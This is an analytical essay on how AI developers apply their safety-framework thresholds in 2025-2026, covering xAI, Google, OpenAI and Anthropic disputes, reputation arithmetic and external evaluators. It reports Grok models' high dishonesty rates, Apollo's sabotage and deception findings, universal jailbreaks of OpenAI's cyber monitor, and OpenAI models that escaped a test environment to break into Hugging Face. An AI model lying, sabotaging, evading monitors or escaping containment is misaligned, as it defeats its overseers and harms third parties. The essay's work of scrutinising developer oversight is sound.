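Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for the company's new programming model. The test had 1,000 questions, so that rate is too far above the limit for chance to explain.

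xAI did offer an explanation, though without mentioning the limit. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer every request that didn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited. It also didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so it saw no serious concern. Yet in the same document, xAI justified running its usual tests by pointing out that people could use the model for general-purpose chat.

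The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its rule. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues on the Midas Project's behalf that a dishonest coding agent may be more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot because it acts on its own. xAI could excuse the breach only by reading an unwritten exception into the rule, and this excuse was weak because anyone could compare the two published numbers.

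Grok Code Fast 1 wasn't the only model above the limit. Grok 4 Fast can answer with or without first reasoning step by step, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a separate result for each mode.

| Model | Date of the results | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63 percent |
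| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49 percent |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46 percent |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27 percent, on a modified test |

The limit doesn't specify how to score a model with two modes, so xAI could argue that Grok 4 Fast passed in the mode that mattered. Instructing the model to be truthful lowered the rates to 21 percent with reasoning and 54 percent without, which would still have left one mode above the limit. xAI wrote in one passage that it had adopted this instruction, and in another that the deployed model's instructions didn't include it.

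The Grok 4.1 figures in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) are within the limit, so that release didn't break the rule. But a model that really lied half the time would score 49 percent or less about one time in four. We also can't tell from one score just under the limit whether a company adjusted its model until it passed or got that result honestly. The same is true of a single pollution reading just below the legal limit in Gujarat.

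The lower rate in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also reflects a change in the test. It comes from "a modified version" of MASK, and xAI doesn't describe the modification. The card lists the result next to 43 percent for Grok 4, the same figure xAI reported in November. If that figure came from the original test, the two results aren't comparable.

The *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under xAI's newer name, SpaceXAI, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". The changelog in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records a correction to the MASK result five days after publication. Repairing a faulty test is reasonable, but outsiders can hold a company to a numerical limit only if they know which version of the test the limit applies to.

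### Google and the updated Deep Think

In Google's case, the dispute was over whether an update was large enough to require new safety tests. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

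The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on this model. If so, users had access to an unannounced model during that week while Google cited evaluations of its predecessor.

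The scores alone don't prove this, because they compare Deep Think with a model that wasn't using the special mode, and the mode may account for part of the gap. But the promise, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much performance increases and not on which model runs underneath, so Google's first reply wouldn't settle the matter even if it were accurate.

The second reply might settle the dispute if the extra evaluations covered the dangers in the framework, but outsiders can't tell without the results. Google's protection from blame thus came partly from the word "material" and partly from how little it disclosed about the model and the tests.

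### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under its framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks on a larger scale. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed all three tests that the company used as early warnings. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

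OpenAI considered these results necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. The security company Irregular found some evidence against a High rating, since the model couldn't solve any of the challenges in one of its tests of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI still applied its High safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The dispute was over a separate set of safeguards, meant to protect against misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken California's Senate Bill 53 by releasing the model without them, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

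OpenAI denied this and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It acknowledged that its framework could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use whenever a model had a High cybersecurity rating, but called the wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require them only when the rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

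Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had neither a robust test nor a defined threshold for it. The company relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and concluded that the model hadn't demonstrated the ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

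Other evidence in the same system card makes that conclusion less certain. OpenAI took the model's success in the network simulations as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that also tested the model, saw that it was still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Neither observation shows that the model could pursue a plan of its own for days, but without a defined threshold nobody could tell how much autonomy would have been enough.

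OpenAI also used different burdens of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that ability, but it didn't use the safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had applied the first standard to autonomy too, the lack of a reliable test would have been a reason to require the safeguards.

OpenAI had some grounds for treating the two differently. A model is unlikely to sabotage its developer unless it has some tendency to misbehave, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use suggested this tendency was low. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low but nonzero rates of deceptive behaviour. But when Apollo instructed the model to sabotage another model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2.

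OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring fell short of the standard for preventing harm that the company would expect of formal safeguards for internal use. If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI probably hadn't met its own requirement.

OpenAI's excuse rested on vague wording and its own private judgment about an ability it couldn't measure well. It published its narrower reading of the rule only in the document that accompanied the release, when that reading already favoured the company. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it beforehand. But companies may sincerely overlook an ambiguity until a real case exposes it. It would be more telling to see whether OpenAI kept to its reading when doing so was against its interests.

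### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw along the way.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed to the February dispute. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly worked independently for days. Johnston argued that this independent work clearly showed long-range autonomy, so OpenAI now needed safeguards against misconduct by the model even under its own reading.

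Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. As Nolan describes the framework, a model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that threshold until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard.

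Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers, followed by a public technical report.

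Johnston believed that the models were above the threshold on a plain reading, but he conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The first route requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

That gap wouldn't help OpenAI with the second route, because Nolan's description of it doesn't mention severity. People would instead argue about whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was really new. Outsiders would need technical details to answer either question, and OpenAI held many of them at that stage.

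Chance is a weaker excuse here than with an ordinary test, because a successful break-in shows that the models could do it at least once. Waiting for a review was reasonable, since early accounts of a security incident are often wrong. But during a review, a developer can avoid saying whether a threshold has been crossed, and its duty to halt development depends on whether one has. OpenAI's later decision to rate Astra as Critical doesn't by itself show whether the models involved in July had already reached that level.

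### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out assessments it had promised. The promise comes from the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each tier requires different safeguards.

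OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but did not mention the tiers in any of the system cards. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control, so its ratings can't replace the missing tier in that category.

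Anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier, so OpenAI had little excuse for the omission itself. But outsiders can't see whether it assigned tiers internally. If it did, it might argue that its framework required the assessment but not its publication. This is closest to chosen obscurity, like that of the builder who keeps no receipts, because OpenAI could easily have printed four numbers for each model.

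### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Under Anthropic's earlier policy, as Semafor summarises it, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on February 24, 2026, replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. Anthropic announced the change, so it wasn't a deniable defection, but the company's reasons for it show how much room its thresholds had left for judgment.

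The first reason was that capability levels set in advance had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and its results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

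When it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain crossing persuaded few people. Government action on AI safety was also slow, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's last reason was that it might be unable on its own to provide the safeguards for higher thresholds. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described protecting models from theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy.

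Competition was also a factor. An Anthropic executive, whom Gallagher identifies as chief scientist Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Gallagher thinks this confirmed Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She considers Anthropic's case the most important because current laws can't stop a company from weakening its own rule.

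Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the development of the new version of the policy, has given the most direct account of how the old version affected judgment. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, at great commercial cost. He also felt pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

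Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. He expected the new policy to make it easier to write honest risk reports, since an unwelcome conclusion would no longer have such severe consequences.

He had an interest in portraying the old policy as harmful, since he had argued for replacing it. But his account was also unflattering to his employer, which makes it more credible. His belief that the decisions were reasonable is weaker evidence, because people under pressure may not notice how the pressure affects them. As with the surveyor who earns a bonus on completed sales, only a comparison with impartial judges could show whether Anthropic's conclusions were biased towards the convenient answer.

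Anthropic's decisions on automated AI research show why such a comparison is necessary. In February 2026, the company decided under its old policy that its model hadn't crossed the threshold, and in November it decided under its new policy that the threshold had been met.

One would expect this order if making a declaration less burdensome had made Anthropic more willing to make one, but also if the models had simply become more capable. The order therefore can't show how much the pressure mattered.

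### Decisions that cost the developer something

Developers have also applied expensive safeguards when they could have argued that the evidence was too weak to require them. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it hadn't shown that the risk was high.

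The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, which annoys customers. Nine months later, the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, but the company had kept the safeguards and continued to improve them.

This counts in Anthropic's favour, though the company described the costs as reasonable. The decision shows that Anthropic would accept moderate costs on uncertain evidence, but not whether it would have accepted a pause on equally uncertain evidence.

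OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex also brought safeguards that the company accepted would sometimes obstruct legitimate work. One was a monitor for high-risk and harmful cybersecurity content, which OpenAI tuned to miss as little as possible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24 percent of the model responses it flagged belonged to those categories. Errors should be less common in ordinary use.

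After giving the rating, OpenAI still had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting around the monitor that work on many different requests, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78 percent of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 attempts per request.

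OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks its own testers had found. It argued that such jailbreaks were difficult to find, that it could detect and ban people who used them, and that it could fix weaknesses quickly. OpenAI also gave the model a stricter rating than it could prove was necessary, judged imperfect safeguards to be sufficient, and adopted a convenient reading of another requirement. Observers could therefore find evidence in the same release that the company was reliable and that it was opportunistic.

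The Critical rating for Astra in September 2026 was probably the most demanding of these decisions, since it brought the strictest requirements in OpenAI's framework. But OpenAI made the decision after the break-in at Hugging Face and the criticism that followed it, so it is hard to know whether the company would have done the same without that pressure. A Critical rating may also have some commercial value, because customers can take it as a sign that the model is exceptionally capable.

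### Enforcement under California law

The February complaint against OpenAI could have become the first test of Senate Bill 53. When Nolan asked the California attorney general's office about it, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders therefore couldn't infer from the office's silence that the state had cleared the company.

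The possible fines are small for companies as large as OpenAI. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, the three violations alleged in September would cost OpenAI $3 million, or about 0.0004 percent of the $730 billion at which Gallagher values the company. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law might damage its reputation more than the fine would.

The legal status of a promise can also change. In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under Senate Bill 53. By July, OpenAI had a separate framework for that law, and Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. If only the newer framework is binding, a breach of the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework might carry no direct penalty under California law.

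Johnston called the alleged February violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which write their own plans. But a prosecutor would have to persuade a court to reject OpenAI's reading of its own framework or its judgment about the model's autonomy.

xAI's limit would leave less to argue about. The company released Grok Code Fast 1 four months before the law took effect, so Senate Bill 53 didn't apply to that release. In December 2025, however, xAI (2025) included the same limit of one half in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. If the company had released another model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent while that framework was in force, its own published figures would have supplied most of the evidence.

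## Whether discretionary thresholds give developers cover

In most of the disputes of 2025 and 2026, the developer had an explanation that outsiders could not disprove. That doesn't yet show that discretionary thresholds encourage deliberate breaches. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. Outsiders judge developers by their visible threshold decisions.
2. Outsiders see these decisions through noise that the developer partly controls.
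3. An honest miss and a deliberate miss look alike.
4. A developer gains more from a miss when the safeguard it avoids is more expensive.
5. People and firms use such cover when they have it.

A miss is a case in which a model has crossed a threshold but its developer doesn't treat it as having done so.

### How well the premises hold up

Specialists judge developers by how they use their thresholds. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collected reactions from people who had followed the policy closely. One of them, Oliver Habryka, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He had also set up a prediction market on whether its commitments would ever force a pause, and by April traders put the chance near zero. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,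 largely accepted the company's reasons for the change but report that some people lost trust in its promises.

These people read safety frameworks unusually carefully, and they were reacting to a change in the rule, which is easier to see than a misjudged threshold. It is much less clear that ordinary customers or investors respond to threshold decisions, and a developer loses income only if they or governments do.

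There is better evidence that developers control part of the noise. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic caused only part of the noise, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about what it meant.

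A decision from the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to tell an honest miss from a deliberate one. One of the two definitions of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research requires the pace of progress to double. In August the company reported that its leading indicators pointed to less than a doubling. METR then checked this against the unredacted report. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

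If Anthropic had biased its judgment in its own favor, outsiders would still have seen much the same thing: a statement that the models fell short and a review that could neither confirm nor refute it. The case also allows a rare comparison of a developer's judgment with that of a reviewer, METR, which had the same data and less at stake. Both leaned the same way on the threshold, which is evidence against a large bias. But METR found that the public account understated the acceleration, an error in the direction that suits Anthropic.

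Misses are also hard to interpret because a test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A model may fail a test despite having the ability, because the testers didn't draw it out or the model concealed it. A developer that misses a threshold crossing can therefore often say truthfully that its tests didn't find one.

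The gain from a miss rises with the cost of the safeguard, partly because a developer that avoids a safeguard saves what it would have cost. Anthropic acknowledged this incentive when it replaced its old policy. German banks, too, skewed their estimates most where doing so saved the most capital. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their saving is, and an accident with an unprotected model could cost more than the safeguards.

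The penalty needed to deter a breach rises in proportion to the gain from it. A developer can't lose more trust than it has, so the threat to its reputation is least likely to deter a breach where the safeguards are most expensive.

When the argument is applied to AI developers, its weakest premise is that they use the cover they have. Banks, pollution auditors and many experimental subjects used theirs, but a large share of subjects didn't, and one experiment on trust found no effect. Collman and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI companies to avoid honest risk assessments "in plausibly deniable ways". They infer this from the companies' incentives and from gaps in five published frameworks, none of which provided for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But a company might also leave out such an estimate because it didn't know how to make one. Better evidence would come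 from a study like the German one, which compared how banks with and without capital at stake rated the same borrower. For example, several developers could assess the same model when only one of them would have to pay for its safeguards.

### How many misses it takes

The earlier arithmetic on misses applies to capability thresholds. If reliable developers miss 20 percent of crossings by honest error and opportunists miss 80 percent, three misses in a row raise the probability that a developer is an opportunist from 50 to 98 percent. If reliable developers instead miss 60 percent and opportunists still miss 80 percent, it takes eleven misses in a row to raise that probability above 95 percent.

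Developers produce this evidence slowly. Suppose a developer decides five threshold questions a year, and in one of them the model has crossed the threshold. If outsiders later learn the truth about one crossing in four, they get one usable result every four years. Three misses in a row would take 12 years to observe and eleven would take 44, but the oldest safety framework dates only from September 2023.

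An opportunist that misses 80 percent of crossings still declares the other 20 percent, so its reputation falls even more slowly. The table shows roughly how long such a developer's reputation would take, on average, to fall from 50 to 5 percent with one crossing a year.

| Reliable developers miss | Outsiders check one crossing in four | Outsiders check every crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of crossings | 130 years | 32 years |
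| 20 percent of crossings | 14 years | 3.5 years |

The observer learns four times as fast by checking four times as many crossings. Reducing honest misses from 60 to 20 percent speeds up learning about ninefold, so better tests would help more than checking more often.

A check often won't settle whether a model crossed a threshold, as with Anthropic's July models. Suppose a developer declares no crossing, a reviewer concludes that there was a 35 percent chance of one, and neither type of developer declares crossings that haven't happened. The probability of no declaration is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.72 for a reliable developer, which misses 20 percent of crossings, and 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.93 for an opportunist, which leaves 80 percent undeclared. The likelihood ratio is 1.29, so the probability that the developer is an opportunist rises only from 50 to 56 percent. An observer would need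 twelve such cases in a row for that probability to pass 95 percent.

Repeated misses may also have a single innocent cause. Imagine that one reliable developer in five has a faulty test that misses every crossing, while the others miss none. Reliable developers still miss 20 percent of crossings on average, but the probability that one misses three in a row rises from 0.008 to 0.2. The probability for an opportunist is 0.512, so three misses in a row raise the probability that a developer is an opportunist to 72 percent instead of 98 percent.

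These miss rates are only illustrative, but some evidence suggests that honest misses are common, at least for the research threshold. Zinner reports that on November 2, 2026, Anthropic told potential investors that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. People with less at stake made similar errors. METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If outside experts also guess too low, a low estimate from Anthropic is weaker evidence of bias.

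### Objections to the argument

The theorem concerns an unlimited number of signals, while a developer makes only a handful of threshold decisions a year, so it is a poor guide to when a developer's reputation will fade. But the argument that thresholds give developers cover depends only on each decision being weak evidence, and outsiders find it harder to see a pattern when there are few decisions.

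The small number of decisions does raise a different problem, because a single decision may be worth more than the whole reputation. In the game between the firm and its customers, a firm that loses all trust earns 1 less in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 9 today. A firm that could gain more than 9 from one breach would commit it even if everyone could see it. If a developer would lose more from a long pause than its reputation is worth, its conduct doesn't depend on whether it could deny a breach. Anthropic's commitment to pause may have been such a case, and the company changed that rule openly instead of secretly bending it.

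Governments and large customers remember longer than the short-lived customers in the original model. They can ask for documents, compare statements from year to year, and withhold contracts. Reputations can still fade with a lasting audience, since Cripps and colleagues extended their result to a single long-lived customer, but such an audience can impose penalties that don't depend on trust. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Lawsuits of this kind follow visible incidents, whereas capability thresholds are supposed to bring in safeguards before any occur. A developer may therefore have little to fear from misjudging a threshold if no incident follows.

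Employees can also expose a false judgment. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff silence would be reassuring if they felt free to speak and had access to the evidence, but it means less when they fear for their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators whatever OpenAI's motive was.

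After a change of leadership or policy, past misses may reveal little about the new managers or the new rule. In models where types can change, such changes help sustain reputations. Real audiences seem to forgive less than those models imply. Mowshowitz quotes Ruby Bloom, who was told in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later that the Responsible Scaling Policy would keep the company safe. When Anthropic weakened the policy too, Bloom treated the two episodes as one pattern. Others gave the company some credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. A new policy may therefore give a developer a partial fresh start, and probably a smaller one each time.

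Developers have also used their judgment against their own interest. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its research threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it declared that it had met the threshold. It could easily have waited, and a developer that took every available excuse would probably have done so.

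But the decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if fewer people had been watching. METR had published its findings five days earlier. On November 6, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. (She works at METR but took no part in the study.) Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and made the determination in an amended prospectus, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The 2026 policy had also made the consequences of a declaration milder, so even a developer of the normal type might have declared the threshold met under these conditions.

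The objection that I would expect developers to press hardest is that tests are too immature to replace judgment.

In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) studied a similar problem, how much discretion to give a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public doesn't but is tempted to create surprise inflation. A rigid rule would prevent the bank from using its knowledge, but complete freedom would let it give in to the temptation. They found that it is best to cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The stronger the temptation relative to the value of the bank's knowledge, the less discretion the bank should have, and in extreme cases it should have none.

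For capability thresholds, a cap would limit the developer's judgment in one direction only. Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100. The developer could declare a crossing at any score if it had other reasons for concern, but it would have to declare one at 70 or above, whatever it believed. An opportunist could still make excuses for not declaring a crossing at 65, but not at 75. A reliable developer would sometimes have to pay for safeguards on a model it rightly thought harmless. The comparison with inflation is imperfect, because a government can measure inflation itself, while an AI developer often runs the test.

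### What the remedies do to the noise

If a developer must treat a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out, reliable developers will make fewer honest misses, so each remaining miss will be stronger evidence of unreliability. If the rate of honest misses fell from 60 to 5 percent, an observer who started at even odds would need only two misses in a row, instead of eleven, to be more than 95 percent confident that the developer is unreliable. But the developer still judges whether it has ruled out a crossing. If tests show only the minimum a model can do, a strict reading of the rule would make ruling out a crossing almost impossible, and many harmless models would need safeguards. The approach works best where safeguards are cheap enough to apply to doubtful cases.

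Fixing the tests in advance stops a developer from choosing among results. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and each available test has a 30 percent chance of missing this. A developer that names one test beforehand has a 30 percent chance of a result that wrongly puts the model below the threshold. If it instead runs five independent tests and can rely on any one of them, the chance of getting at least one such result is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Anthropic gave up its prespecified tests in 2024 partly because they went out of date. A developer could reduce that problem by choosing its tests shortly before it examined each model and giving the list to an outsider. Fixing the tests in advance wouldn't help if the developer chose weak ones.

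Fixed thresholds remove most of the doubt about whether a developer broke its rule, but someone must still respond to the breach. xAI published both its limit on lying and a test result far above that limit, and released the model anyway. A threshold may also be based on the wrong measure. It is probably most useful as a cap of the kind described above, with judgment allowed only to add caution.

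Outside reviewers can see evidence that the public can't, but their verdict is also a noisy signal. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer has failed to notice that its model crossed a threshold, and that reviewers never report a miss that didn't happen. If an independent reviewer reports 90 percent of real misses, a clean review lowers the probability of a miss to 9 percent. If a reviewer who depends on the developer for future work reports only 30 percent, a clean review lowers it to 41 percent. The Gujarat reform addressed this dependence by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having their work independently re-checked. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have chosen their own evaluators.

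### Outside review by December 2026

Anthropic's November determination may not trigger the mandatory external review in its policy. The review is required when a heavily redacted report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the research threshold. Anthropic based the determination on future models and the overall pace of progress, and didn't think its newest release had crossed the threshold. Whether the clause applies is therefore a matter of interpretation, which the policy leaves to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review.

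Where the clause does apply, its terms are fairly strict. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic can redact the reviewers' copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. It can't stop them from publishing criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

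Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, could see more than reviewers of a finished report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

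In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds, citing TechCrunch, that Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are better for readers than the terms of METR's separate study of research acceleration, which let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public.

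Other evaluators at Anthropic have less independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs the company's permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

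OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and covers assessments with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms of the others.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Scale or limits |
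|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | One training run at first |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

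These projects concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. None is tasked with checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so they would do little to expose a misjudgment like the one critics alleged over GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, though they might produce relevant evidence.

Critics also say the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such work yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also acknowledged that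 METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Apollo's right to report these limits may be as important as the access itself. Apollo can publish what employees have told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this affects its conclusions. Readers can then treat the refusal as weak evidence, since OpenAI may have innocent reasons for refusing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

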